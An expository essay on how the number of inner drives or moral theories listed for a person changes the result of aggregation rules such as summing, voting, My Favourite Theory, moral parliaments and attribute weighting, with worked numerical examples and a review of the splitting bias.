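# How splitting or merging a person's inner drives changes the result of aggregating them

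## What is being combined, and why the number of drives is arbitrary

Some theories of decision describe a person as a group of inner drives, or subagents, such as ambition and comfort. The drives have conflicting preferences about the person's options, and the theories treat the person's choice as the result of combining those preferences. An aggregation rule is a procedure for combining them into one choice or one ranking of the options. It may add up scores, count votes or imitate a negotiation.

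Applying such a rule requires a list of the person's drives. That list is a decomposition of the person, and its granularity is how finely it divides their motives. Ambition can be one entry, or it can equally well be split into a wish for money, a wish for status and a wish to be good at something. Both lists describe the same person, so ideally they would lead to the same recommended option, but under many familiar rules the recommendation depends on which list is used.

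Researchers in economics, psychology and marketing have modeled one person's choices as the result of several utility functions, according to Ambrus and Rozen's *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*. Binder's *Plural identities and preference formation* applies voting theory to one person's several values and identities, and some psychotherapists ask clients to speak for their "parts" one at a time. Other writers doubt that minds have such parts. They hold that a mind is one process with inconsistent preferences, and that subagents are a convenient way to describe it. If they are right, it is even clearer that the number of drives depends on how we choose to describe the mind.

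### A person with three drives

A person must choose between a demanding job, staying at home, and part-time work. The model gives each drive a utility for each option, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the option would satisfy the drive. The figures here and in the variations below are invented for illustration.

| Drive | Post | Home | Part-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
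| Comfort | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Family | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Ambition "ranks" the post first, or "votes" for it, only in the sense that 0.9 is the largest number in its row. When we add the columns, we also assume that 0.9 for ambition and 0.9 for family stand for the same amount of satisfaction. That is a large assumption, but we will accept it for now.

The simplest rule gives every listed drive the same weight (headcount weighting) and adds up the scores. Home gets 1.9, part-time work 1.7 and the post 1.4. Home also wins a majority vote against each of the other options, by two drives to one, because comfort and family both rank it first.

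Now strike out "ambition" and write "money", "status" and "mastery" in its place, each with ambition's row of numbers. The sums become:

- post: 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 3.2
- home: 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.3
- part-time: 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.7

Home has dropped from first place to last. The result of the vote also changes, since three of the five drives now rank the post first. The only difference is that one of the person's motives now has three names instead of one.

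Two entries for ambition would have been enough to reverse the ranking by sum. With *k* entries, the totals are 0.9*k* + 0.5 for the post, 0.2*k* + 1.7 for home and 0.5*k* + 1.2 for part-time work, which come to 2.3, 2.1 and 2.2 at *k* = 2. The vote would only be tied, two against two.

Merging drives can distort the result just as splitting them can. Suppose the describer decides that comfort and family are one drive, "private life", and gives it the average of their rows (0.25, 0.85 and 0.6). The sums are now 1.15 for the post, 1.05 for home and 1.10 for part-time work. The post wins narrowly, even though the scores for ambition haven't changed.

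The winner changes because the list counts the motives unevenly. Entering all three drives three times each would give 4.2, 5.7 and 5.1, and home would still win. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) calls a voting rule homogeneous if repeating the whole set of ballots any number of times leaves the winners unchanged. Homogeneity doesn't prevent the winner from changing when one motive gets three ballots and the others get one each, and lists of human motives are uneven in this way.

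### Why no list is the natural one

Psychologists have not agreed on a list of human drives. Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, reviewed attempts since the 1930s and found little consensus among them. They counted 13 instincts in McDougall, 44 "variables of personality" in Murray, 5 kinds of need in Maslow, 16 "ergs" in Cattell and 56 motives in Wicker and colleagues. A later study, *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, instead counts 23 for Murray, 12 for Maslow and 10 for Cattell, perhaps because each man published more than one version of his list. It also notes that psychologists have yet to agree that separable motives exist at all.

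Talevich and colleagues stopped looking for a single level. They collected 161 motives, had people judge which were similar, and grouped them using cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping similar items. The resulting tree has five levels. Meaning, Communion and Agency are at the top, with nine clusters below them that each divide further, so a researcher can "zoom in" or out depending on the question.

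That suits research but doesn't help someone who wants to add up drives. At the level of nine clusters, Family has its own, while what the example calls ambition would probably be split between Mastery & Competence and Financial & Occupational Success. Two entries for ambition are enough to tip the sum towards the post. The tree also doesn't show how much each branch should count. Talevich and colleagues sorted motives by similarity of meaning and deliberately left aside how strongly people want them, so a cluster may be large only because the literature has many words for that kind of motive.

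Research on values, the broad goals that guide people across situations, gives a more basic reason to doubt that there is a right number. Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory distinguished ten values, including power, security and hedonism, and arranged them in a circle so that neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Hundreds of studies then treated the ten as separate things, but Schwartz had described a continuum, later likened to the circle of colours, and had written of his own division that the "partitioning of the space is arbitrary". In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 values and told researchers to use the 19, the original ten, four broader groups or even two, depending on their purpose.

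The expansion from ten values to nineteen was uneven. Power became three values: dominance over people, control of resources, and "face", meaning the protection of one's prestige. Hedonism remained one. If someone weighted every value on the list equally, power's share would rise from 10 per cent to about 16, and hedonism's would fall from 10 per cent to about 5. Schwartz and colleagues did not propose using their list this way, and the shift is not a fault in the list as psychology, though it would be a serious fault in a decision rule.

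Evidence can count against a proposed split. Schwartz and colleagues checked their distinctions against data, including a new questionnaire given to 6,059 people in ten countries, and some failed. For example, the definition of stimulation mentions excitement, novelty and challenge, which look like three separate motives, but they lay so close together in people's answers that the researchers kept stimulation whole. However, this evidence bears on which distinctions are useful for describing and predicting people. A coarse list and a fine list can both pass that test, and then the data don't settle how many drives each motive should count as when they are combined.

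Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show why it is hard to infer the number of drives from a person's behaviour. Even if a researcher has a complete theory of how the selves' preferences combine, the model typically has no testable implications unless something limits the number of selves. They measure irrationality by how often a person violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing an option the person would not have chosen leaves the choice unchanged. For example, someone violates it by choosing home from all three options but the post when part-time work is unavailable. The range of such behaviour that a given rule is guaranteed to reproduce grows linearly with the number of selves, so adding selves can always account for odd choices. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information on the number of selves from another source, and the history of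 motive lists suggests that this will be hard to get.

### Any number of subagents: a theorem

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) specifies, for one model, exactly how free a describer is to choose the number of drives. The paper is mainly about neural networks, but it takes many of its examples from people, such as their desires to eat, sleep and play.

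In the model, an agent is a probability distribution *P* over a finite set of outcomes. The agent's preferences and its probabilities are two faces of one thing: its utility for an outcome *o* is log *P*(*o*), so that the outcomes it favours are the ones to which it gives high probability. Several agents *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ, with weights *β*₁, …, *β*ₙ that add up to one, combine into a larger agent by logarithmic pooling:

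log *P*(*o*) = *β*₁ log *P*₁(*o*) + … + *β*ₙ log *P*ₙ(*o*) − log *Z*

Here *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The larger agent's utility is the weighted sum of its members' utilities, up to that constant.

Theorem 11 of the paper goes from the whole to the parts, starting with any agent *P* that gives every outcome a positive probability. For any number *n* ≥ 2 of subagents, and any weights of which at least two are positive, there are *n* distinct distributions, none equal to *P*, that pool to exactly *P*.

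A short proof is to choose all but one of the subagents freely and then solve the equation for the last. In an invented example, a person chooses the post with probability 0.2, home with 0.5 and part-time work with 0.3, and has two subagents with weight one half each. Suppose the first is rather ambitious, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The second must then be proportional to *P*(*o*)² divided by those numbers, which gives 0.08, 1 and 0.36, or about 0.06, 0.69 and 0.25 after rescaling. Multiplying the two subagents' probabilities for each option, taking square roots and rescaling gives the original 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A different first subagent would require a different second one, but the combined distribution would be the same. The same method works with more subagents, so two of three can be chosen freely, or nine of ten.

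Requiring the list to include certain drives does not determine the rest of it either. Lee and colleagues prove, under similarly mild conditions, that one can fix some subagents in advance and still complete the list with two or more others so that the whole pools to *P*.

The result shows that, in this model, the whole does not determine its parts, but not that the parts are anything one would recognise as human motives. Lee and colleagues describe the subagents as genuinely different perspectives, but the theorem requires only that they not be identical, and the proof suggests generating the freely chosen ones by slightly perturbing a single reference distribution. A list of ten subagents might thus be one subagent and nine near-duplicates. Lee and colleagues also caution that their decompositions need not be interpretable by humans or correspond to any identifiable mechanism.

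The weights in the model always add up to one, so a longer list of subagents means smaller shares. If a subagent is split into parts that pool to the original and divide its weight between them, the larger agent stays the same. The choice of list therefore doesn't affect the result in that case, but it can when every new entry gets a full vote.

### Copying, dividing and refining

So far "splitting a drive" has covered several operations that differ in what happens to the drive's gain.

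Copying replaces a drive with several that each have its full preferences and share a single gain. For example, someone who is thinking about a quiet Sunday and writes down "rest", "relaxation" and "no stress" has copied one motive. The same Sunday fully satisfies all three, and satisfying one leaves no less for the others. Money, status and mastery were copies in the example above.

In dividing, by contrast, the new drives must share the old drive's gain. For example, someone may want a pay rise for a new roof, a holiday and a child's savings, but a euro spent on the roof can't be spent on the holiday. Suppose that ambition is a wish for income, that the three purposes take equal shares of it, and that satisfaction is proportional to the share. Each new drive then has a third of ambition's row, or about 0.3, 0.07 and 0.17. The sums stay at 1.4, 1.9 and 1.7, and home still wins. In a majority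 vote, however, small utilities count as much as large ones, and the post wins by three drives to two. A modeller can also undo the division without noticing, because rescaling each new drive's scores to ambition's original range, to put them on a common scale, turns the thirds into copies.

Refining replaces a drive with different facets that together make up the original. Wanting to eat well, for example, includes wanting food that tastes good and wanting food that is healthy. Both favour a ripe peach, but they disagree about cake. Ambition can be refined into money, status and mastery. The rows for the post, home and part-time work are 1.0, 0.0 and 0.5 for money, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.2 for status, and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8 for mastery, which benefits from free afternoons for practice. The three rows average to ambition's 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, so headcount addition gives the same totals as copying did,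 and the post wins. The vote has a new winner, part-time work, which beats the post because mastery, comfort and family prefer it, and beats home because money, status and mastery prefer it.

| How the list treats the drives | Sums (post, home, part-time) | Highest sum | Majority winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition, comfort, family | 1.4, 1.9, 1.7 | Home | Home, 2 to 1 |
| Ambition copied three times | 3.2, 2.3, 2.7 | Post | Post, 3 to 2 |
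| Ambition divided into thirds | 1.4, 1.9, 1.7 | Home | Post, 3 to 2 |
| Ambition refined into three facets | 3.2, 2.3, 2.7 | Post | Part-time, 3 to 2 |
| Comfort and family merged | 1.15, 1.05, 1.10 | Post | Tie between post and home, 1 to 1 |

Majority voting has now chosen each of the three options for the same person, depending on how the drives are listed. The table also shows why a remedy for one operation may fail for another. Dividing a drive doesn't change the result of plain addition, but copying one can. Either operation can change the result of a majority vote.

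Merging reverses the three operations by removing the duplicates, adding the shares back together, or averaging the facets. Averaging loses information, because the row 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 alone doesn't show that some part of ambition would rather have the afternoons free.

Real motives seldom fit under one heading. Money and status partly overlap, and Schwartz and colleagues' "face" includes elements of both power and security. Whether two drives are copies also depends on the options available. Money, status and mastery had identical rows when the options were the post, home and part-time work. If a famous institute also offers a fellowship that pays almost nothing, the rows differ, because the fellowship's utility is perhaps 0.1 for money, 0.8 for status and 0.9 for mastery.

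Schwartz and colleagues report a case of this from survey research. They originally treated security as a single value covering both personal safety and order in society. When a study in Italy, Spain and Germany measured the two separately, concern for order in society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, and concern for personal safety did not predict it at all. Someone who asked only about matters on which the two agree would have taken them for a single value. Removing a drive that looks like a duplicate is therefore safe for the current options but may be a mistake if the options change.

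### Clones among the options and clones among the drives

Much of the theory available for these problems concerns elections, and its meaning changes when the voters are parts of one person. Binder, for example, allows each part to find some options impossible to compare, as a parent might refuse to rank a child against a sum of money. Binder then asks for a procedure with a few reasonable properties, adapted from Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining individual rankings into a social one. With two or more parts and at least three options, every such procedure makes one part's preferences the person's own, and the person cannot compare options which that part cannot compare. The proof holds however finely the person is divided, but how troubling the result seems depends on the division. A person ruled by "family" might seem devoted, while rule by "a short commute" would be absurd. Binder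 points to a 1986 discussion by Kelsey of how counter-intuitive such one-part rule looks when the objectives are very narrow.

Of the borrowed ideas, clones look the most useful here and need the most care. Tideman's clones are candidates. Two or more candidates, but not all of them, are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate level with one of them or between two of them. In the example, the options are the candidates, so these are option clones. Part-time work in the mornings and part-time work in the afternoons would be option clones if every drive ranked them next to each other. Drive clones are drives with the same preferences over the options, as money, status and mastery were when they first appeared. In a table with a row for each drive and a column for each option, option clones are extra columns and drive clones are extra rows.

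Tideman's criterion, independence of clones, requires roughly that adding or removing a cloned candidate should not affect whether the winner comes from the clones or from outside them. It places no condition on extra rows. Tideman shows that the alternative vote, in which the candidate with the fewest first places drops out and those ballots pass to the next name on them, satisfies the criterion apart from some trouble with ties. If the drives vote under that rule and ambition is listed once, home wins immediately with two of the three first places. If ambition is listed three times, the post wins immediately with three of five. A rule can therefore satisfy Tideman's criterion and still give a different result when a drive is copied.

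Election theory has no ready-made criterion for deciding which rows are duplicates, because voters with identical ballots are still separate people. If three voters submit the same ballot, each has a claim to be counted, and a rule that ignored two of them would be unacceptable. But if three rows are just different names for ambition, they have no such claim to be counted separately. The ballots look the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires information from outside the table.

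In the original example, comfort and family have different utilities but the same ranking: home, then part-time work, then the post. They are therefore drive clones under any rule that uses only rankings. A simple ban on duplicates would remove one of them, leaving one drive against ambition and turning home's victory into a tie. Yet wanting an easy life and wanting to be with one's children are clearly separate motives.

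## Giving each drive a weight

When ambition got three names in the example, headcount weighting tripled its influence. An obvious fix is to decide how much ambition counts before splitting it and make the parts share that amount. Under conserved weight, the parts' weights add up to the original drive's weight, and a merged drive gets the total weight of the drives it combines.

### The example with conserved weight

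Suppose ambition, comfort and family each start with a weight of one third. The weighted sums are a third of the earlier totals: 0.47 for the post, 0.63 for home and 0.57 for part-time work. Money, status and mastery then replace ambition, each with ambition's utilities and a weight of one ninth. Together they contribute 3 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.3 to the post, the same as ambition did alone. Their contributions to the other two options also match ambition's, so the sums don't change and home still wins. In a weighted majority vote, where each drive's vote counts in proportion to its weight, the three copies together have a third of the vote, and home beats the post by two thirds to one third.

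In general, copies with weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ and the same utility *u*(*o*) add (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ) × *u*(*o*) to the sum for an option *o*, so only their total weight matters. Facets with different utilities add their total weight times the weighted average of those utilities. Refining ambition into facets therefore also leaves the sums unchanged if ambition's original utility for each option was that average, as it was in the example.

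| List of drives | Weights | Weighted sums (post, home, part-time) | Weighted majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition, comfort, family | 1/3 each | 0.47, 0.63, 0.57 | Home |
| Ambition copied three times | 1/9 for each copy | 0.47, 0.63, 0.57 | Home |
| Ambition refined into three facets | 1/9 for each facet | 0.47, 0.63, 0.57 | Home |
| Comfort and family merged | 2/3 for the merged drive | 0.47, 0.63, 0.57 | Home |
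| Ambition divided into thirds | 1/9 for each part | 0.27, 0.59, 0.46 | Home |

The sums in the last row have changed because dividing ambition reduced its influence in two ways. Its parts share one gain, so each has a third of ambition's utilities, and each also has a third of its weight. Home still wins here, but the division changes the winner for a person with weights of 0.6 for ambition and 0.2 for each of the others. Before the division the sums are 0.64, 0.46 and 0.54, and the post wins. Afterwards they are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and home wins. To keep the sums unchanged, a modeller who divides a drive can either leave the utilities as thirds and give every part the full weight, or stretch each part's utilities back to ambition's range and share out the weight. The sums change if the modeller both stretches the utilities and gives every part the full weight, or does neither.

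For the same person, splitting a drive can change the result of a vote even when its total weight is conserved. When ambition has 0.6 of the vote, the post beats every other option. If ambition is split into money, status and mastery at 0.2 each, mastery again votes with comfort and family against the post, and part-time work beats both other options by 0.6 to 0.4. The result changes because ambition's single vote hid a disagreement among the three drives within it.

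Another problem is that the thirds came from counting the entries on the first list. Someone who started with the five-entry list and weighted its entries equally would have given money, status and mastery a fifth each. Merging those three into ambition while conserving weight would give ambition three fifths, and the post would rank first. Conserving weight protects the result from later changes to the list but keeps any unevenness in the first list, so the starting weights need some other source.

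### My Favourite Theory

Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty ask what a person should do when unsure which moral theory is right. They weight each theory by the person's credence in it, meaning the probability the person gives to its being true. Credences shouldn't depend on how many theories are on the list, but the simplest rule in that literature still has the splitting problem.

Under the rule called My Favourite Theory, people should follow the theory in which they have the most credence. Edward Gracely suggested it in 1996, and Gustafsson and Torpman defended a more elaborate version in 2014. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, test it on the case of Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism that permits the killing and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids it, so under the rule she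 should kill. Then she learns of a subtle distinction, realises that her utilitarianism was really two slightly different theories, and gives each 30 per cent credence. Both still permit the killing, but the theory that forbids it now has the most credence, so under the rule she should refrain.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, illustrates the reversal with a choice of lunch. A diner has 60 per cent credence in consequentialism, on which eating meat is permissible, and 40 per cent in a theory on which it is seriously wrong. The rule allows the meat if consequentialism counts as one theory, but forbids it if the 60 per cent is split between act-consequentialism and rule-consequentialism so that each gets less than 40 per cent.

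Sophie's total credence in utilitarianism stayed the same, but the verdict reversed because the rule follows the theory with the largest single weight and doesn't add the weights of theories that agree. Conserving total weight helps only if the rule adds those weights together. Following the strongest drive would fail in the same way. If ambition has a weight of 0.5, family 0.3 and comfort 0.2, the strongest drive favours the post. If ambition is split into three copies of about 0.17 each, family becomes the strongest drive and the person stays at home.

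Gustafsson and Torpman answered that two theories count as versions of the same theory if and only if the person is certain never to face a situation in which the theories prescribe different things. This settles Sophie's case if her two utilitarian theories never prescribe different things in practice.

MacAskill and Ord reply that the principle makes matters worse in other cases. In their example, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit, unequally distributed, and a slightly smaller one, equally distributed. She has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total. Her other 98 per cent is in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but she is unsure how much more, so she divides it equally among 98 versions. All of them favour the equal distribution here, but the principle counts them as separate theories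 because they differ in a few rare cases. Utilitarianism is therefore her favourite theory, and if she follows the rule she will choose the larger total, which she is 98 per cent sure is wrong.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, answers with a dilemma. Either the objectors think Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, which is a different rule with serious problems, or they think the 98 versions belong together. If the versions do belong together, there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. Gustafsson adds that a bias against theories with many versions "may be founded", since a theory is worse to the extent that its details are arbitrary. He also mentions a variant by Tarsney that pools theories as far as their contents allow values to be compared, and then follows the most plausible pool.

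The dilemma has some force, but the defence of the bias does not carry over to drives. An arbitrary number in a moral theory may be a reason to doubt the theory, but a motive with several facets is no less real than a simple one. It would be strange for someone's ambition to count for less because they could describe it in more detail. The grouping principle also transfers badly. Money, status and mastery can have the same utilities for the post, home and part-time work but different utilities for the badly paid fellowship. If the person might ever be offered such a fellowship, the principle would count money, status and mastery as three drives.

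Gustafsson goes on to reject My Favourite Theory, for a reason unrelated to how theories are counted. A person has credence of one half in each of two theories and expects news that will raise one of them, whichever it is, to 1/2 + *ε*, where *ε* is less than 1/4. After the news, the person can choose an option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, or an option worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory picks the first option whichever theory the news favours. But before the news, the plan of following the rule has an expected value of 5(1/2 + *ε*) + 1(1/2 − *ε*) = 3 + 4*ε* on each theory, which is less than the 4 that the person would get for certain by planning to choose the second option.

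My Favourite Option, the rule of choosing the option most likely to be permissible, does add up the credences of theories that agree, so splitting Sophie's utilitarianism doesn't change its result. In Tracy's case it gives the answer that MacAskill and Ord want. But it ignores how much better one option is than another. MacAskill and Ord's Ursula divides her credence almost equally among three theories that value four options as follows.

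| Theory and credence | A | B | C | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theory, 33% | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second theory, 33% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Third theory, 34% | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose Ursula holds option A and switches whenever most of three theories prefer another option. Two prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A′ to C, so she switches three times and ends with A′, which all three theories rank below A. A person who settled every pairwise choice by a weighted vote of drives could likewise end with an option that every drive ranks below the first, even if the weights were conserved when drives were split or merged.

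MacAskill and Ord favour maximising expected choice-worthiness, which is again a weighted sum, with each theory's value for an option weighted by the credence in that theory. Splitting does not change its result, for the reason given above, but it needs values that can be compared across theories, just as adding up the drives' utilities needed utilities that could be compared across drives.

### Seats in proportion to credence

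Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a person unsure which moral theory is right might imagine a parliament of moral theories. Newberry and Ord develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism can give 90 of 100 seats to utilitarians, or nine seats to each of ten varieties of utilitarianism. If the varieties have the same views on the choice at hand, the result is the same either way, because delegates vote as individuals.

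My Favourite Theory is like a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. Newberry and Ord point out that only under such a constitution does the outcome depend on which delegates belong to which party. Their example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, and on that theory only the pie, her favourite dish, is permissible. She has another 30 per cent in a version that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent in a theory that forbids pork. My Favourite Theory picks the pie, because the human-centred party is the largest. My Favourite Option picks the linguine, which is permissible on theories with half of her credence, more than any other dish. Now suppose the human-centred party splits into two factions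 of 20 per cent each over a point that doesn't affect the choice of dish. The party that counts pigs is then the largest, so My Favourite Theory switches to the linguine. My Favourite Option still picks the linguine, because the split doesn't change how much of her credence permits each dish.

Kira's case also shows that a shared label is a poor guide to which theories should share a weight. Three of her four theories are forms of utilitarianism, and someone describing her could enter them as one theory with a weight of 80 per cent, but they disagree completely about dinner.

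Newberry and Ord prefer a third procedure, in which the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would settle the matter, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small party's votes are then worth bargaining for, which gives the delegates a reason to look for compromises. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates can be deceived about this because they are imaginary. In Kira's case, Newberry and Ord expect a compromise on the lentil curry, to which nobody strongly objects.

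The model has acknowledged weaknesses. Its majorities can cycle, as Ursula's do. Treating decisions one at a time can lead to a series of choices that is worse than some other series according to every theory, and treating a whole life's decisions at once is too complicated to be practical. These problems don't come from the seating, which works as intended.

Later versions still give each theory influence in proportion to the person's credence in it, but they change the procedure. Plant gives each theory's representative a share of the person's money and time that matches the credence in that theory. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) turns a similar idea into a bargaining theory. When each theory has one negotiator, the number of seats can't reflect the credences, so they have to enter the bargaining formula itself. In Nash's formula,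 they enter as exponents.

### Strengths of motive are not probabilities

Putting the drives in the same parliament doesn't solve the problem, because their weights don't have to add up to the same total after a drive is split. Sophie had to keep her total the same because the two utilitarianisms exclude each other and together cover everything she meant by the word. By the laws of probability, her credences in them must add up to 60 per cent. No such law applies to motives such as money and status, because they don't exclude each other, and a person who wants one very much can still want the other.

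Someone might rate the strength of their drives out of ten and give ambition 8, comfort 8 and family 9. Asked about the facets of ambition, they might give money 8, status 7 and mastery 6. These answers are sensible together. Dividing each rating by the total makes the weights add up to one, like credences, but ambition gets 32 per cent if it is entered as a single drive and 55 per cent if its three facets are entered separately. Normalising doesn't settle whether ambition should be entered as 8 or as 21, the sum of its facets.

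What the person needs is a meaning of "weight" under which the parts really do add up, and decision analysis offers one. In the standard model, which Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, sets out, the value of an option *x* is

*v*(*x*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*x*₁) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

where each *v*ᵢ scores the option on one attribute from 0 to 1, and the weight *w*ᵢ measures how much it matters to go from the worst level of that attribute to the best. A job's attributes might be its salary, its hours and its prestige. Analysts arrange them in a value tree, with broad objectives at the top and the attributes that spell them out below. The weight of an objective is then by definition the sum of the weights beneath it, since moving every part from worst to best is the same as moving the whole.

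For drives, this suggests asking about changes instead of how strong each motive feels. The person imagines the worst outcome on offer for ambition, for comfort and for family, then says which they would most want to raise to its best and how the others compare. Their answer for money, status and mastery taken together then limits the weights the three can have separately. The additive model requires that the person's preferences on one attribute not depend on the levels of the others. Pöyhönen remarks that this condition often fails and that analysts usually don't check it. Copies of the same drive are an extreme failure, because once the person has the gain under the name "status", there is nothing left to gain under the name "money", so the weight of a set of copies is the value of that gain counted once.

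### When a long list is evidence

Someone might object to conserving weight at all. Suppose a woman is asked what matters to her in a job, and she says money, status, getting really good at something and, after a pause, time with her family. Three of her four answers concern ambition, and merging them into one entry with a fixed weight seems to discard a clue about how much ambition matters to her.

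The number of names a person gives to a drive can be evidence of its strength, but how strong that evidence is depends on how the list came about. Suppose a woman lists four drives, three of them facets of ambition and one concerning family. Before hearing her answer, we thought the right weight for her ambition was equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, so our best estimate was 0.4. If 60 per cent of people with the stronger ambition name three facets of it unprompted, against 30 per cent of people with the weaker, her answer makes the higher weight twice as likely as the lower. The estimate then rises to 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.3, or about 0.43. If she was instead filling in a form with three boxes for career goals and one for family, everyone would have named three, and the estimate would stay at 0.4. Weighting every listed drive equally would give ambition 0.75 in both cases. These figures are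 invented, but no plausible figures would make the number of names itself a measure of strength.

So the objection affects how large ambition's total weight should be, but not the rule for dividing that total. If there is evidence of a stronger concern, we can raise ambition's weight once, by as much as the evidence warrants, and then keep the total the same however ambition is split further. Otherwise we would count the same evidence again every time someone found another word for the concern.

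Knowing who drew up the list and what the person had in mind when giving the original weight would help to tell a stronger concern from an artefact of the list. A standard questionnaire splits motives the same way for everybody, so its layout is not evidence about any one respondent. If "ambition" originally meant only money, status and mastery are newly discovered concerns and the total should go up, but it should stay the same if the word already covered all three.

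Removing one want can also help show whether the others are separate. Suppose the woman wins a lottery and no longer needs a salary. If she loses all interest in the demanding post, status and mastery were probably other names for her want for a salary. If she still wants the post for the respect and the practice, they were separate wants. But the original weight may already have included them, so this doesn't show that it was too low.

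The most direct evidence is what she would give up. An interviewer can ask how many free afternoons a week it would take for her to turn the post down, once before she lists the facets and again some weeks later, without the list in front of her. A lasting rise in that number suggests that she has learned something about herself. A rise that appears only while she can see the list suggests that the list itself caused it, and experiments on weighting give good reason to suspect this.

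### What people do when asked for weights

These experiments concern attributes of options, such as the features of a job or a power plant, rather than inner drives, but both tasks involve dividing a fixed total among the entries on a list. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave subjects value trees with the same three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes, so some objectives appeared in more detail than others. If weights were conserved, an objective would get the same total weight however many attributes it had.

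The parts of the tree with more detail got significantly higher weights, an effect that later writers call the splitting bias. It appeared with several weighting techniques, but was somewhat weaker when weights were derived from people's judgments of whole options than when people gave a weight to each attribute. Weber and colleagues' explanation is that detail makes an objective more salient and easier to bring to mind. When weighting drives, a person with three words for ambition will therefore tend to give it a larger share of the total, and normalising the weights so that they add up to one doesn't correct this.

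Ten years later Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected to the way researchers had interpreted such results. The early experiments reported averages over large groups, and an average may not describe any individual. Averaging also pulls weights towards equality, because opposing preferences cancel out. Pöyhönen's thesis gives an example with two objectives, one divided into two attributes and the other into four. On average the subjects weighted the two objectives almost equally, at 0.47 and 0.53, but when they weighted the attributes, the more detailed objective's total was 0.64. But one subject gave the detailed objective nearly the same weight both ways, 0.77 when weighting the objectives and 0.79 when weighting the attributes.

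The objection is only partly right. If every subject had been consistent, the averages would have been consistent too, so a shift of that size means that at least one subject's weights changed. We can't tell from the averages how many subjects changed their weights, or whether some changed them in the opposite direction.

Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, looked at individuals and found that dividing an attribute could raise or lower its weight, and could even change the order of importance. They attribute this to people using numbers mostly to express a ranking. A subject who thinks one attribute matters far more than another may write 100 and 90, and so may a subject who thinks it matters only slightly more.

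Pöyhönen's thesis shows how much this habit can change the weights. In one common method, a person first gives the least important attribute 10 points, and might then rate four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70. In another, the same person first gives the most important attribute 100 points, and might then rate the four 70, 80, 90 and 100. The order is the same, but after normalisation the top attribute has 50 per cent of the weight in the first case and 29 per cent in the second.

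When a person rates drives in even steps, splitting one drive can inflate its weight. Suppose someone rates family 100 and ambition 90, which gives ambition 47 per cent of the total. If ambition is split into money and status, the same person rates family 100, money 90 and status 80. Ambition's two parts now have 170 of the 270 points, or 63 per cent.

The weight can also fall, most clearly with methods that use only a ranking. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen show that these methods give biased weights after a split even if the person is fully consistent. One of them, SMARTER, assigns weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two ranked attributes, and about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 to three. If a person's true weights are 0.6 for ambition and 0.4 for family, ambition ranks first and gets 0.75. If ambition is then split into money at 0.32 and status at 0.28, family ranks first and gets 0.61, leaving 0.39 for the two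 parts of ambition. This is the same reversal as Sophie's, in a method meant for practical use. If ambition's true weight is instead 0.9 and both its parts outrank family, the same split raises its assigned weight from 0.75 to 0.89.

Most of these subjects were students with no stake in the outcome, who answered on paper and had no chance to reconsider. Pöyhönen had seen no reports of the biases from real applications, which she says is because practitioners don't check for them. In a small follow-up, learning about the method reduced the biases, though she calls the results very preliminary.

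### Anchoring on equal shares

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, asked employees of an electric utility to weight the environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system. Each employee did this twice, once with a hierarchical method and once with a non-hierarchical one. In the hierarchical method, people first weight the broad objectives and then divide each objective's weight among its attributes. If an objective has a weight of 0.7 and its three attributes get 50, 30 and 20 per cent of that, their final weights are 0.35, 0.21 and 0.14. In the non-hierarchical method, people weight all the attributes at once.

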